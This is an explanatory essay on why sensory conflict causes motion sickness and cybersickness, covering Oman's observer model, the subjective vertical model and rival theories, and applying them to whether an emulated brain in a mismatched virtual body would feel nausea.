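# Nausea from Sensory Conflict in Virtual Bodies, and Whether an Emulated Brain Would Suffer It

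## Nausea, the senses of motion, and the question about emulated brains

Motion sickness is the nausea, pallor, sweating, drowsiness and sometimes vomiting that real or apparent motion brings on. Descriptions of it at sea go back to about 400 BCE, but it can also occur without travel. Cha, Golding and colleagues (2021) describe two examples in *Motion sickness diagnostic criteria*, a consensus document of the Bárány Society, an international body of balance specialists. People felt sick in the nineteenth century on the "haunted swing", a fairground ride in which the room turned around a nearly motionless audience, and in the 1950s in flight simulators. Virtual reality headsets now cause the same complaint, called cybersickness.

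The most cited explanation for motion sickness is sensory conflict, a difference between the motion signals the brain receives and those it expects from its model of the body and past experience. If that explanation is right, badly matched signals from any source might make a brain sick, including signals from a simulated body attached to a brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain). Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, but we can still ask whether one would feel nausea in a poorly made body, whether the nausea would pass, and whether switching off pain would relieve it.

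### What nausea is

Nausea is the unpleasant sensation of an urge to vomit, and vomiting is the forceful emptying of the stomach through the mouth. Nausea often leads to vomiting, but Zhong, Shahbaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mechanisms of Nausea and Vomiting* that severe nausea can occur without vomiting and, less often, vomiting without nausea. The two also seem to depend on partly different brain regions. Circuits in the brainstem control the vomiting reflex, while researchers think nausea arises in higher regions, including the cerebral cortex. A model of the brainstem alone might therefore produce all the commands for retching without feeling nausea.

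Motion sickness includes more than nausea, so some studies are easy to misread. Under the Bárány Society's criteria, a person can qualify with symptoms from any one of five groups: stomach trouble, sweating or pallor, drowsiness, dizziness, and headache or eyestrain. Many experiments use the Misery Scale, on which people rate themselves from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 to 5 cover dizziness, sweating, headache and similar symptoms. Nausea starts only at 6, retching is 9 and vomiting is 10. A group that averages 3 feels unwell, but most of its members are probably not nauseated.

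Nausea also differs from pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling the experience of such damage. Nausea can be just as unpleasant, and *Chronic unexplained nausea in adults* describes it as ranging from uncomfortable to agonizing. But a passenger with a queasy stomach has no injury and does not usually feel as if there were one. Nausea also has a different function. *Sensory signals for nausea* (Hu, Loureiro and Zhang, 2025) describes it as defending against swallowed poisons and teaching people and animals to avoid whatever came before it.

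The nerves that trigger pain and nausea are also largely separate. Nociception, the detection and signalling of actual or threatened damage, starts in specialised sensory neurons, including some in the ganglia beside the spinal cord and in the trigeminal ganglion, which serves the face. Most nausea signals enter through the vagus nerve or the area postrema, a brainstem structure that detects toxins in the blood. Motion instead causes nausea mainly through the vestibular system, which consists of the balance organs of the inner ear and the brain regions that receive their signals.

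Nausea does resemble pain in that only the sufferer feels it. *The psychophysiology of nausea (2002)* calls it a private sensation. Changes in the stomach's rhythm and a rise in the hormone vasopressin tend to accompany it, but neither is the feeling itself, so researchers ask people to rate their nausea, often by marking a point on a 100-millimetre line. In rats, they look for behaviour that goes with nausea in people, or for habits such as eating clay, which rats do after drugs that make humans vomit. *Detection of Nausea-Like Response in Rats by Monitoring Facial Expression* reports that clay-eating was no use as a measure in rats on a high dose of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, because these animals, probably the sickest, ate so little of anything.

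Unlike an emulated human, an emulated mouse could not tell us whether it felt nauseated, so its failure to report nausea would be weak evidence that it felt none. IASP's notes on pain state that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain, and there is no obvious reason to treat nausea differently.

### How a brain tracks its body's motion

Vision supplies the first evidence of motion. When a person walks forward, the whole scene flows outward across the retina, and a flow that fills the visual field nearly always means that the observer is moving. But a passenger in a stationary train who sees the neighbouring train pull out feels a lurch in the opposite direction. Virtual reality depends on this illusion of self-motion, which is called vection.

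The vestibular organs in the inner ear also sense motion. Each ear has three semicircular canals, which respond to rotation, and two otolith organs, the utricle and the saccule, which respond to linear acceleration and gravity. When the head starts to turn, the fluid in the canals lags behind and pushes on a membrane, the cupula, which bends the hair cells at its base. In a long, steady turn the fluid catches up and the signal fades, so the canals detect changes in rotation well but steady rotation poorly.

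The otoliths have a more serious limitation: they cannot tell tilt from travel. *When gravity is not where it should be* gives the standard case, in which tipping the head back displaces the hairs of the utricle just as accelerating forward does. In symbols, the otoliths respond to

f = a + g

where a is the acceleration of the head, g is the contribution of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and f is their sum. The brain gets f and has to work out the parts. Take a forward acceleration of 1.7 metres per second squared, a fairly brisk start in a car. Because 9.81 × sin 10° is also about 1.7, the front-to-back push on the utricle is the same as if the passenger had leaned back ten degrees and gone nowhere.

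Other signals normally settle the matter. A real tilt involves a rotation, which the canals detect. Walls and horizons provide visual cues, and pressure on the feet or seat provides bodily ones. The brain combines these signals to estimate which way is up, so bad information from one sense can make it misinterpret another.

Proprioception, the sense of where the limbs and trunk are, comes from receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. The canals respond the same way whether a person turns the head on a still body or sits upright in a turning chair, but the signals from the neck muscles and joints differ. These receptors and those in the skin also carry information about gravity, as *Watching the Effects of Gravity* notes.

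Besides information from the senses, the brain draws on its own commands to move. When it sends one, it keeps a copy, called an efference copy, and can use it to predict what the eyes, ears and muscles should register next. These predictions are the "expected" half of sensory conflict.

### Reading in a car

When a passenger reads a book on a winding road, these signals conflict. The page and the reader's head both move with the car, so the eyes register an almost motionless scene, while the canals register each bend and the otoliths register braking. Proprioception registers a seated body that is not walking, though its muscles keep bracing against forces the reader did not produce. The reader also cannot see the road to predict the next bend. Keeping the print in focus takes some effort too. Head movement triggers a reflex that rotates the eyes the opposite way, which is useful for watching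 a fixed landmark, but Akdal, Özçelik and colleagues (2023) observe in *One simple question detects motion sickness susceptibility in migraine patients* that a reader in a vehicle has to suppress it.

In *Sick of being driven?*, Metzulat, Metz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,999 adults in Germany, Poland, Sweden and Spain, about 30 percent of whom had been carsick as adults. Among those in the carsick group who could say how often it happened, 48 percent felt sick often or always when reading, more than for any other activity, and 45 percent did when using a smartphone. Stopping the activity had helped 72 percent of the group, and taking over the driving had helped 54 percent. A driver goes through the same bends as everyone else in the car, but can see the road and knows the next movement in advance.

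These are memories, and people may misremember what made them ill. For a direct test, Liu, Inoue and Wada (2023), in *Subjective Vertical Conflict Model with Visual Vertical*, put 27 people on a small self-driving vehicle that wove through a slalom for 20 minutes at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. Each person rode it twice on separate days, once looking ahead and once reading and writing on a tablet. Average sickness was higher with the tablet, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference in peak sickness was not significant (p = 0.079). Six people felt no sickness on either ride. Another felt mild nausea after about eight and a half minutes with the tablet and was close to retching a minute later, when the vehicle had already stopped. The result fits the conflict account, but the tablet gave riders a task as well as blocking their view, so the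 study can't show that sensory conflict alone caused the difference.

Susceptibility varies widely. Akdal and colleagues found that 11 of 74 healthy people could not read in a car or bus without becoming sick, against 79 of 92 patients with vestibular migraine, a form of migraine that brings attacks of vertigo. People who get sick in cars also tend to get sick in headsets. In *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025) had 22 people read from a laptop in the back seat during a drive around Delft and, in a separate session, sit on a fixed chair wearing a headset that showed a virtual street spinning and tilting around them. Symptom scores in the two settings correlated at 0.51. Ten minutes in the headset produced higher sickness ratings than up to an hour on the road.

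### An emulated brain in a simulated body

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's outputs by reproducing its internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast this with a simulation, which need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style without capturing the brain processes that produced the text. If the diarist were a sailor, the language model might complain convincingly of seasickness even though nothing in it corresponds to a vestibular system. A faithful emulation of the sailor would complain because of the same internal processes that made the sailor complain, so its complaint would be much better evidence of nausea.

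Virtual embodiment means giving a person or an emulated brain a simulated body whose senses and movements replace or supplement the physical ones. For an emulation, software would have to turn the brain's motor signals into movements of the simulated body, and turn the simulated surroundings into the signals that eyes, ears, muscles and hormones would have supplied. Errors could make the scene lag behind the head's movements or give the limbs the wrong length. A designer might also leave out the inner ear. The brain would then not receive the signal for a still head, because the vestibular nerve fires steadily even when a person is motionless. However, a missing signal might do less harm than a wrong one, since people with no vestibular function do not get motion sick, even in very rough seas.

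Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside the separate dispute over whether an emulation could feel anything. The question here is whether a badly matched body would make an emulated brain feel sick, assuming the brain can feel what the original could.

### What "analgesia" could mean

Analgesia is the relief or prevention of pain. An engineer could give emulations virtual painkillers in at least three ways, and these have different implications for nausea.

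The simplest approach would be to remove the input from damage-sensing nerves. The simulated body would then send no nociceptive signals, as if a perfect local anaesthetic had reached every pain fibre. Pain might still occur, since IASP's notes state that pain and nociception are different phenomena and that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. This approach seems even less likely to prevent nausea, because the signals that provoke motion sickness come from the eyes and the inner ear and would continue.

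An engineer could instead reproduce the action of opioid drugs such as morphine, which relieve pain by acting on receptors in the nervous system. This would require a more detailed emulation, because a model that contains only neurons and their connections has no opioid receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that present models mostly omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. Zhong and colleagues list two types of opioid receptor, mu and kappa, among those through which drugs and other stimuli provoke vomiting, so accurately reproducing morphine's action might also reproduce this side effect.

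The most ambitious version would block the stage at which any signal becomes unpleasant. The emulation would still register a burn or a lurching horizon but would not mind either. However, there may not be a single such stage. If pain and nausea become unpleasant through shared machinery, one intervention could relieve both, and perhaps hunger and fear too, but if each has its own machinery, blocking pain's would leave nausea as bad as before.

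### Four questions

The original question about an emulated brain in a badly matched body therefore breaks into four, which call for different evidence.

1. **Does mismatch cause nausea?** Conflicting signals usually arrive together with other things, such as physical shaking, unsteady posture or a demanding task. If the conflict is sufficient by itself, a simulated body could cause nausea with no physical motion anywhere.
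2. **Which parts of the brain are needed?** An emulation of the cortex alone might have no means of detecting a vestibular mismatch, and an emulation of the brainstem alone might detect it and feel nothing.
3. **Does the nausea last?** In people sickness often fades with continued or repeated exposure as the brain revises what it expects, a process known as adaptation. An emulation with fixed connections might be unable to make that revision. It might also have no equivalent of taking off the headset.
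4. **Does each kind of analgesia touch it?** Silencing damage signals, imitating opioids and blocking unpleasantness itself need separate answers, and a drug that relieves pain in a hospital patient tests only the mechanism by which that drug works.

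## Theories of why mismatched motion signals cause nausea

Whether mismatched signals cause nausea depends partly on what counts as a mismatch, and researchers' views on that have changed. Nineteenth-century physicians commonly blamed seasickness on poor blood flow to the brain or on disturbance of the abdominal organs. In 1882 William James noted that people without vestibular function seemed to be immune, and researchers began to suspect the inner ear. Overstimulation of the inner ear by strong motion doesn't seem to explain the sickness, because running, jumping and dancing stimulate it strongly but don't normally make people sick, while some people feel ill in a wide-screen cinema with their heads still.

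### From disagreeing senses to failed predictions

In 1931 C. A. Claremont proposed that seasickness comes from a clash between sensations that normally go together. James Reason and J. J. Brand developed this idea into a classification in their 1975 book *Motion Sickness*, which *Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference* (Oman and Cullen, 2014) reproduces. The classification covers conflicts between vision and the bodily sense of motion, and between the semicircular canals and the otoliths. In each pair, the two signals can contradict each other, or one can arrive without the other. A passenger watching waves from a ship gets contradictory signals. A pilot in a fixed simulator with a wide screen sees motion without feeling it, and the reverse happens to someone reading a map in a moving car.

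Reason rejected his own definition three years later, in a 1978 paper on what he called neural mismatch. He argued that the sense organs respond to different things at different speeds, so the brain cannot just check one against another. Their signals often differ in harmless situations. Bos (2007), in *Why cybersickness*, gives the example of someone turning steadily about an upright axis in a lit room. The canals' signal fades while the eyes still register the rotation, but this does not generally make people sick. Conversely, a sailor who is used to a ship may feel nauseated after coming ashore, even though signals from the eyes, inner ears and feet all indicate that the ground is still, because the brain has learned to expect a moving deck.

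In Reason's theory, the conflict is between the signals the brain receives and those it expects. A headset image that doesn't match the inner ear's signals creates a conflict only because the brain has learned how the two usually go together.

Reason took the mechanism from two earlier researchers. Erich von Holst had suggested in 1954 that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to cancel the sensations the movement will cause, which leaves only sensations with an outside cause. Richard Held, who studied people wearing prism glasses, added a memory of which sensations usually follow which commands. Reason called this memory the neural store. *Computational Model of Motion Sickness* explains that the store can also supply expectations for passive motion if the person can predict it. On this theory, sickness should be worse when the mismatch is larger or affects more senses, and should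 fade as new experiences enter the store.

Reason described the store too loosely for anyone to calculate anything with the theory in this form. He also gave no reason why a brain would compute a mismatch, other than to cause sickness.

### The observer model

Charles Oman, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a reason by treating the brain as a control system. His *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict* (1982) gave the theory its first mathematical form, and his *Motion sickness* (1990) revised the model. The equations below follow the revised version in his *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*.

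Engineers who need to steer a vehicle often cannot measure everything about it directly, and their instruments are noisy. They therefore use an "observer", a program that runs a model of the vehicle alongside the real one. The observer predicts what the instruments should read and uses any mismatch to correct its estimate of what the vehicle is doing. Oman proposed that the brain does the same for the body.

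Three equations describe the body itself:

dx/dt = A x + B u

u = m + n

y = S x + e

Here x is the true state of the body, a list of the positions and velocities of its parts, and dx/dt is the rate at which that state changes. The matrix A describes how the body moves if nothing acts on it, and B describes how commands and forces change that movement. The total drive, u, is the sum of the brain's motor commands, m, and pushes from outside, n, such as the heave of a ship. The sense organs turn the state into signals, y, in a way that the matrix S describes, and they add some random noise, e. (Oman's own symbol for the signals is a, which would clash with the a for acceleration.)

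The brain cannot read x directly, so it runs a copy of the system:

dx̂/dt = Â x̂ + B̂ m + K c

ŷ = Ŝ x̂

c = y − ŷ

The hats mark the brain's own versions. Its estimate of the body's state is x̂, the signals it expects are ŷ, and Â, B̂ and Ŝ are its models of the body and the sense organs. The sensory conflict is c. K sets how strongly each part of the conflict corrects the estimate, and it gives noisy senses less weight. (Oman subtracts the other way round, which only changes the sign of K.)

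Suppose that someone in a faulty headset turns her head to the left at 20 degrees per second.

1. Her brain sends the command m to the neck muscles and keeps a copy.
2. The copy drives the internal model, which predicts a turn of 20 degrees per second, a matching signal from the canals, and a scene that sweeps to the right at the same speed.
3. The canal signal arrives as predicted, but the headset draws the scene sweeping past at 24 degrees per second. The visual part of c is therefore 4 degrees per second.
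4. Through K, the brain moves its estimate of the turn a little above 20. It now expects a slightly stronger signal from the canals than it is getting, so the visual error has produced a vestibular conflict as well.
5. If the same error recurs every time she turns her head, her brain can revise Ŝ until it expects 24. The conflict then disappears.

Correction through K happens within moments and doesn't change the internal model, whereas revising Ŝ changes the model and takes practice. An emulation with fixed connections might still be able to correct through K but not revise Ŝ.

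In these equations, a passenger is worse off than a driver because the passenger's prediction leaves out the outside push n, while a driver can predict some of it.

In Oman's model the same c that corrects the estimate also causes the nausea. He first ignores the sign of each part of the conflict, because errors in opposite directions seem to be equally nauseating. He then weights the parts and adds them up:

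q = w₁|c₁| + w₂|c₂| + w₃|c₃|

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the vestibular, visual and proprioceptive conflicts and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. The vestibular weight has to be large, since people without vestibular function seem to be immune. But the other two cannot be zero. In experiments by Oman's group, people wearing prism goggles eventually felt sick while writing or building structures out of cans on a desktop, even without moving their heads. A virtual body with its hands in the wrong place might therefore cause some nausea even if its inner ear worked perfectly.

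The weighted conflict q then goes through two filters side by side. Each one smooths its input twice:

T dz₁/dt = q − z₁

T dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₂

Here z₁ is the conflict after one round of smoothing and z₂ is the conflict after two. The time constant T is how long z₁ takes to cover 63 percent of the distance to its new level after a sudden change in q. Oman set T to one minute for the fast filter and ten minutes for the slow one. The slow filter has about five times the gain of the fast one, and its output also amplifies the fast filter's response. Nausea begins only when the result crosses a threshold, and then grows roughly as a square.

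This arrangement reproduces several familiar features of motion sickness. A single stumble produces a conflict, but the filters average it away before it reaches the threshold. A continuing conflict takes several minutes to cause nausea, which can go on rising for a while after the motion stops. Once someone has felt ill for a long time, one more head movement can make the nausea jump almost immediately. Oman designed the filters with these features in mind, so reproducing them is not independent evidence for the model. His 1982 version failed to reproduce the rapid rises and falls late in a bout, and he revised it. The revised version still leaves out the waves of nausea people feel when they are very sick, and what happens to the accumulated conflict when they vomit.

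### Errors about which way is up

In Oman's model, a conflict in any sense can cause nausea. In 1998 Willem Bles, Jelte Bos and colleagues in the Netherlands proposed that nausea comes only from a difference between the sensed and the expected direction of gravity. They had noticed that people get sick only when gravity seems to change relative to the head. Bos and Bles built the first model of this subjective vertical theory in *Modelling motion sickness and subjective vertical mismatch detailed for vertical motions*.

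To find gravity's share of the otoliths' combined signal, f = a + g, the brain could take an average over a few seconds, because gravity is constant while the accelerations people produce for themselves are brief or go back and forth. In symbols:

dv/dt = (f − v)/τ − ω × v

Here v is the sensed vertical, the brain's running estimate of gravity's contribution, τ is the averaging time, about 5 seconds, and ω is the head's rotation as the canals sense it. The last term, a cross product, turns the estimate when the head turns, so that a nod does not feel like a change in gravity. Averaging also explains the illusion of tilt in a centrifuge. People at first feel that they are moving, but gradually come to feel tilted instead, because the brain begins to count the steady sideways force as part of gravity.

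The same calculation, applied to the signals the internal model predicts, gives an expected vertical, v̂. The conflict is the length of the difference between the two verticals, d = |v − v̂|, in metres per second squared.

This theory offers an explanation for why the frequency of motion matters so much. Irmak, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Validating models of sensory conflict and perception for motion sickness prediction*, work out the conflict that straight back-and-forth motion would produce. For each unit of acceleration, its size is

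r / √((G − τr²)² + (1 + Hτ)²r²)

where r is the rate of shaking in radians per second (2π times the number of cycles per second), and G and H are the strengths with which errors about gravity and acceleration correct the internal model. When the shaking is very slow, r is close to zero and so is the conflict, because the internal model keeps up. When it is very fast, the term τr² becomes huge and the conflict shrinks again, because the averaging wipes out the motion. The conflict is greatest somewhere in between. Vertical motion does in fact sicken people most at about 0.2 cycles per second, or one wave every five seconds, and motion above one cycle per second rarely makes anyone sick.

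Experiments with rotating chairs also support a special role for gravity. After the chair has turned at a constant speed for a while, the canals stop signalling the rotation. If the rider then tips the head towards one shoulder, the canals wrongly signal a rotation about a tilted axis. A real rotation of that kind would change the direction of gravity relative to the head, but the otoliths register no such change. A few of these head movements are enough to make most people ill. Yet astronauts who repeated the experiment on Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, could roll their heads repeatedly without getting sick. *Moving in a Moving World* (2016) takes this as direct evidence that the effect depends on gravity. The canals gave the same false signal in orbit, but there was no gravity signal for it to contradict.

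The theory has also had some practical success. Drivers lean their heads into a bend, while passengers' heads tend to swing outwards. Wada, Fujisawa and Doi (2017), in *Analysis of Driver's Head Tilt Using a Mathematical Model of Motion Sickness*, simulated a slalom at 30 kilometres an hour and found that leaning the head into the bend reduced the predicted sickness. In earlier experiments by Wada's group, passengers who imitated the driver's tilt got less sick. The 2017 study also applied the model to the head movements of six men in a real car. The model predicted less sickness when the men drove than when they rode as passengers, but the researchers did not measure how sick the men felt.

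### A worked example

To turn the conflict d into a number of sick people, Bos and Bles used a curve that levels off, followed by the same kind of double smoothing as Oman's:

h = (d/b)² / (1 + (d/b)²)

12 dp₁/dt = 85h − p₁

12 dp/dt = p₁ − p

The scaled conflict h runs from 0 to 1, b is the conflict at which h reaches one half, and p₁ is the result after one round of smoothing. The percentage of people who vomit is p, and t is the time in minutes. Wada and colleagues credit this scheme to Bos and Bles and list the constants for a later version that also handles rotation: b = 0.5 metres per second squared, a time constant of 12 minutes, and a maximum of 85 percent, since some people never vomit. A conflict of 0.5 is small, equivalent to an error of about three degrees in the direction of gravity.

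Suppose that the conflict jumps from zero to exactly b and stays there. Then d/b = 1, so h = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and p heads towards 85 × 0.5 = 42.5 percent. Solving the equations for a steady input gives

p(t) = 42.5 × [1 − (1 + t/12) e^(−t/12)]

After 12 minutes the bracket is 1 − 2/e, or 0.264, so the model predicts that about 11 percent of people will have vomited. After an hour the bracket is 1 − 6e⁻⁵, or 0.960, which gives 41 percent. The same calculation for half and twice the conflict gives:

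| Conflict | After 12 minutes | After 1 hour | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = b/2 | 4% | 16% | 17% |
| d = b | 11% | 41% | 42.5% |
| d = 2b | 18% | 65% | 68% |

If the conflict of size b stops after 12 minutes, p keeps rising for another seven minutes, to about 15 percent, and then falls. The percentage of people who have vomited cannot fall, so after the motion stops, p is better treated as a general index of sickness.

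The last column matters for whether nausea persists. The model predicts that a conflict of size b will keep 42.5 percent of people sick after a day, a month or a year, because it assumes that b, the time constant and the internal model never change. But sailors usually get better, and both Reason and Oman expected people to relearn. Oman admitted that his model could mimic adaptation but not predict it. Wada later extended the subjective vertical model to include some learning of the vehicle's motion. The equation is therefore not evidence that an emulated brain in a mismatched body would stay sick forever.

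The example also assumes that something keeps d at b. In the full model, feedback pushes the expected vertical towards the sensed one, so a fixed error does not last. Bos concludes that a motionless person looking at a motionless scene will not get sick, even if the scene misleads them about which way is up. A virtual room with a permanently tilted floor should therefore be harmless until its occupant starts to move.

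### Rival explanations

Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen proposed in 1991 that postural instability, a prolonged failure to keep the body under control, causes the nausea. In their theory, people become unsteady before they feel sick, and they stay sick until they regain control. Several studies have found that people who sway more are more likely to become ill, and in 2002 Smart, Stoffregen and Bardy reported that unsteadiness predicted later sickness from a moving visual scene. The theory also explains some facts usually cited as evidence for sensory conflict, such as why drivers get sick less than passengers (drivers have learned to brace for bends) and why lying down or supporting the head reduces sickness.

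The usual objection is that people also get sick while sitting or lying in a centrifuge, where they have little balancing to do. Supporters can reply that seated people still have to steady the head and trunk, but this reply is weaker for people who are lying down. People without vestibular function are also a problem for the theory, because they find it almost impossible to dodge obstacles while running and so should be unusually prone to sickness if instability caused it. The unsteadiness may instead be another result of the conflict. In Oman's model, the same error signal triggers corrections to posture and, much more slowly, nausea. Sway should therefore come before nausea under either theory, so the order of events cannot decide between them.

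According to eye movement theory, which Sheldon Ebenholtz and colleagues set out in 1994, moving scenes and head movements trigger reflexive eye movements, and signals from the straining eye muscles then cause nausea. *Gaze Under Strain* (2026) includes the theory among the main explanations of cybersickness and suggests that prolonged visual motion makes it harder to keep the gaze steady. This could explain why a moving scene sickens people who are sitting still. Blind people can also get motion sick, which is consistent with the theory because their eyes can still move. However, people move their eyes all day without feeling ill, so supporters would have to show that a particular kind of eye movement causes nausea and separate its effect from that of the moving scene that triggers it.

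Michel Treisman's poison hypothesis, published in *Science* in 1977, tries to explain why sensory conflict causes nausea. Many poisons disturb vision, balance and coordination, so for most of evolutionary history an unexplained mismatch between sensory signals could have been a sign that an animal had eaten something toxic, and vomiting would sometimes have saved its life. On this account, ships and headsets trigger the same defence by accident, even though vomiting doesn't help. In support of the idea, Kenneth Money and Bob Cheung reported in 1983 that dogs vomited less readily in response to certain poisons after surgeons had removed their inner ears.

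Babies are a problem for this hypothesis. They put many things in their mouths and would seem to need the defence badly, but Bos reports that they never get motion sick before they move about by themselves. They become susceptible as they learn to walk, and their susceptibility increases until about the age of 20. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the alarm depends on predictions about movement, which young babies have not yet learned to make, but the supposed defence would still be missing at an age when it would be useful. The dog experiment also does not show what the reflex evolved for, because the inner ear might contribute to vomiting for other reasons. Some physiologists think motion sickness is a side effect of the connections that let the vestibular system adjust blood pressure when the body changes position.

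Golding and Gresty (2016), in *Biodynamic hypothesis for the frequency tuning of motion sickness*, try to explain why motion at 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per second is so sickening by looking at how people control their movements. They found that at around 0.4 cycles per second, people moved from side to side by pushing with the legs and keeping the torso upright. At somewhat lower frequencies, people varied, mixing this tactic with tilting the body. Golding and Gresty suggest that uncertainty over which tactic to use makes tilt and travel hard to tell apart, and that a vehicle moving at these frequencies challenges perception and movement control at the same time.

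Bos and Bles attribute the same peak to the averaging that separates gravity from acceleration, so the two accounts are rival explanations of the frequency. They are compatible as explanations of why mismatched signals cause nausea, since a brain that does not know which tactic to prepare will also make poor predictions. The movement-control account fits sideways motion best. It explains less clearly why a ship's vertical motion is also most nauseating at about 0.2 cycles per second, because leaning does not counteract vertical motion.

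### The charge that conflict theory can explain anything

Stoffregen and Riccio also criticized conflict theory directly in 1991. They argued that its supporters had treated "conflict" as a real thing in the brain without showing that it exists. Nobody can list everything a brain expects, so a supporter can always find a conflict after someone gets sick, and can decide that there was none, or too little, when someone stays well.

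The objection that sensory conflict theory cannot be falsified is partly right. Oman wrote that doctors should not count nausea as motion sickness unless they also judge a sensory conflict to be present, and under that definition no case could count against the theory. Defining the condition by real or apparent motion, as the Bárány Society does, avoids this circularity. Some defences of the subjective vertical theory also seem to have been devised afterwards to save it. The theory implies that a scene rotating about an upright axis should not sicken anyone, but such scenes make some susceptible people mildly ill. Its proponents replied that the axis might not have been quite vertical, or that viewers might have slightly misjudged the vertical. Either may be true, but an experimenter could hardly rule out every such small error.

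The mathematical versions of the theory are easier to prove wrong. Irmak and colleagues tested three models of motion perception, including the subjective vertical model, against published experiments on both perception and sickness. All three could match the motion people feel in centrifuges and rotating chairs. But the settings that best matched perception did not best predict sickness, and no settings captured the full range of sickness. The researchers estimate that tipping the head in a rotating chair is about 100 times as sickening as moderate side-to-side motion. They also warn against adding filters to make a model fit, because with enough filters it could match any pattern of sickness. These failures count against the three models but don't rule out other versions of the theory. They do mean that none of these models can be relied on to predict how sick an emulation would get.

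The evidence that conflict signals exist has improved since 1991. Oman and Cullen describe cells in the vestibular nuclei of rhesus monkeys that respond strongly when a turntable rotates the animal. When the monkey makes a similar head movement itself, their average response is 70 percent smaller, and for movements in a straight line it is 61 percent smaller. If the monkey turns its head while the turntable is moving, the cells respond only to the turntable's part of the motion, as a signal for unexpected motion should. But by 2014 nobody had shown that these cells connect to the circuits for nausea, and moving stripes alone had failed to activate those that respond to rotation. This is a difficulty for explanations of cybersickness, in which a moving picture is often the only stimulus. Recording from these cells lets researchers measure conflict, but to show that conflict causes nausea,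 they need to change it and see whether the sickness changes too. They have tried to do this by applying small electric currents to people's inner ears.

### Predictions for a brain without a physical body

In Oman's version of conflict theory, it makes no difference whether a signal comes from a real ear or from software. An emulated brain should feel nauseated if it predicts its sensory signals, compares them with what arrives, and passes the error on to working nausea circuits. The size of the error depends on what the brain has learned, not on how unrealistic the body is. A brain newly copied from a human would expect a human body, and could get sick in a virtual body that would be comfortable for a brain that had grown up in it.

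This also makes it less certain that leaving out the inner ear would be safe. Long-standing vestibular loss may protect people, but sudden vestibular disease often causes nausea. Oman and Cullen expect a persistent mismatch after the loss, because the brain still predicts signals that no longer come. An emulation of a healthy person that woke up without an inner ear would be more like a new patient than one who had lived with the loss for years. It might need time to relearn what to expect, and would need neural connections that can change.

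The subjective vertical theory predicts less nausea from most design faults. Arms of the wrong length or a badly drawn hand should not cause nausea unless they disturb the brain's sense of which way is up. Delays and errors in how the simulated otoliths combine gravity with acceleration would be far more likely to cause it. Oman's results with prism goggles suggest that the theory may be too optimistic about the other faults, since people who kept their heads still while sitting at a desk got sick anyway.

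If postural instability causes the nausea, an emulation should get sick only if it has to balance. A simulated body with weight, momentum and slow muscles could make it sick even though it has no physical body. If the software kept the simulated body upright automatically, the emulation should not get sick however wildly the scene moved, whereas conflict theory predicts that it still would. An engineer could test this much more cleanly on an emulation than on a living person, because nobody can relieve a person of all muscular effort without changing much else.

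If eye movement theory is right, an emulation with no simulated eye muscles, or with muscles that sent back no strain signals, should not get sick from a moving scene. Under Golding and Gresty's account, slow swaying at 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per second should cause the most nausea, at least in a brain that had learned to control a human body. The worst frequency might be different for a brain that had learned to control a much smaller or larger body.

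Treisman's hypothesis adds no separate prediction about which signals would cause nausea. If an emulation reproduced the circuits that evolved to detect poisoning, a mismatch could set them off even though the emulation has no stomach to empty and cannot swallow poison. The response would be useless to the emulation, but it is equally useless to ferry passengers, who get sick without having been poisoned.

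## Experiments that alter the inner ear's signals in people

Galvanic vestibular stimulation applies weak electric currents behind the ears to alter the vestibular signal without moving the head. The technique is two centuries old, and researchers now use it to change sensory conflict directly. Austin, Willett and Clark (2026) explain in *Motion sensations, postural sway, and side effects for copolar galvanic vestibular stimulation* that the positive electrode lowers the firing rate of nearby vestibular nerve cells, while the negative electrode raises it. With one electrode behind each ear, firing falls on one side and rises on the other, as it does when the head turns, so the brain responds to the current much as it would to a movement.

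### The same ride with opposite currents

Allred, Gopinath and Clark (2025), in *Validating sensory conflict theory and mitigating motion sickness in humans*, used such currents to make ten people more or less motion sick. Lucchesi describes the procedure in *A Sensory Conflict May be What Causes Motion Sickness*, a magazine article that quotes Allred. Each participant visited the laboratory three times and sat in the dark on a sled that slid from side to side. The motion was the same each time, but the current differed. The researchers designed one current to reduce the conflict and an equal and opposite one to increase it. The third visit was presumably the baseline, with a sham current or one that should have had no effect on sickness.

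To design a helpful current, researchers first have to calculate the conflict that the ride alone would cause. If the current adds an amount s to the arriving signal y, the observer model's conflict with the expected signal ŷ becomes

c = y + s − ŷ

Suppose at some moment the arriving signal is 4 units higher than the brain expects. A current that subtracts 1 unit reduces the conflict to 3, and the reverse current raises it to 5. The conflict changes sign when the sled changes direction, so the current has to keep changing with it. The current also affects ŷ, because the brain uses each conflict to correct its estimate of how the body is moving. The designer therefore needs a running model of the brain's expectations as well as a record of the sled's motion.

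Sickness was 26 percent lower with the helpful current and 56 percent higher with the harmful one (p = 0.0055). If both figures have the same baseline, the harmful current made people about twice as sick as the helpful one did (1.56 / 0.74 ≈ 2.1). The larger increase fits Oman's model, in which nausea grows faster than the conflict does. But with only ten people, the difference between 26 and 56 could easily be due to chance.

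This is better evidence for conflict theory than a comparison of ships or fairground rides, because only the current changed on the sled. A rougher sea causes more conflict, but also more noise, fear and effort to stay upright, any of which might make passengers sick.

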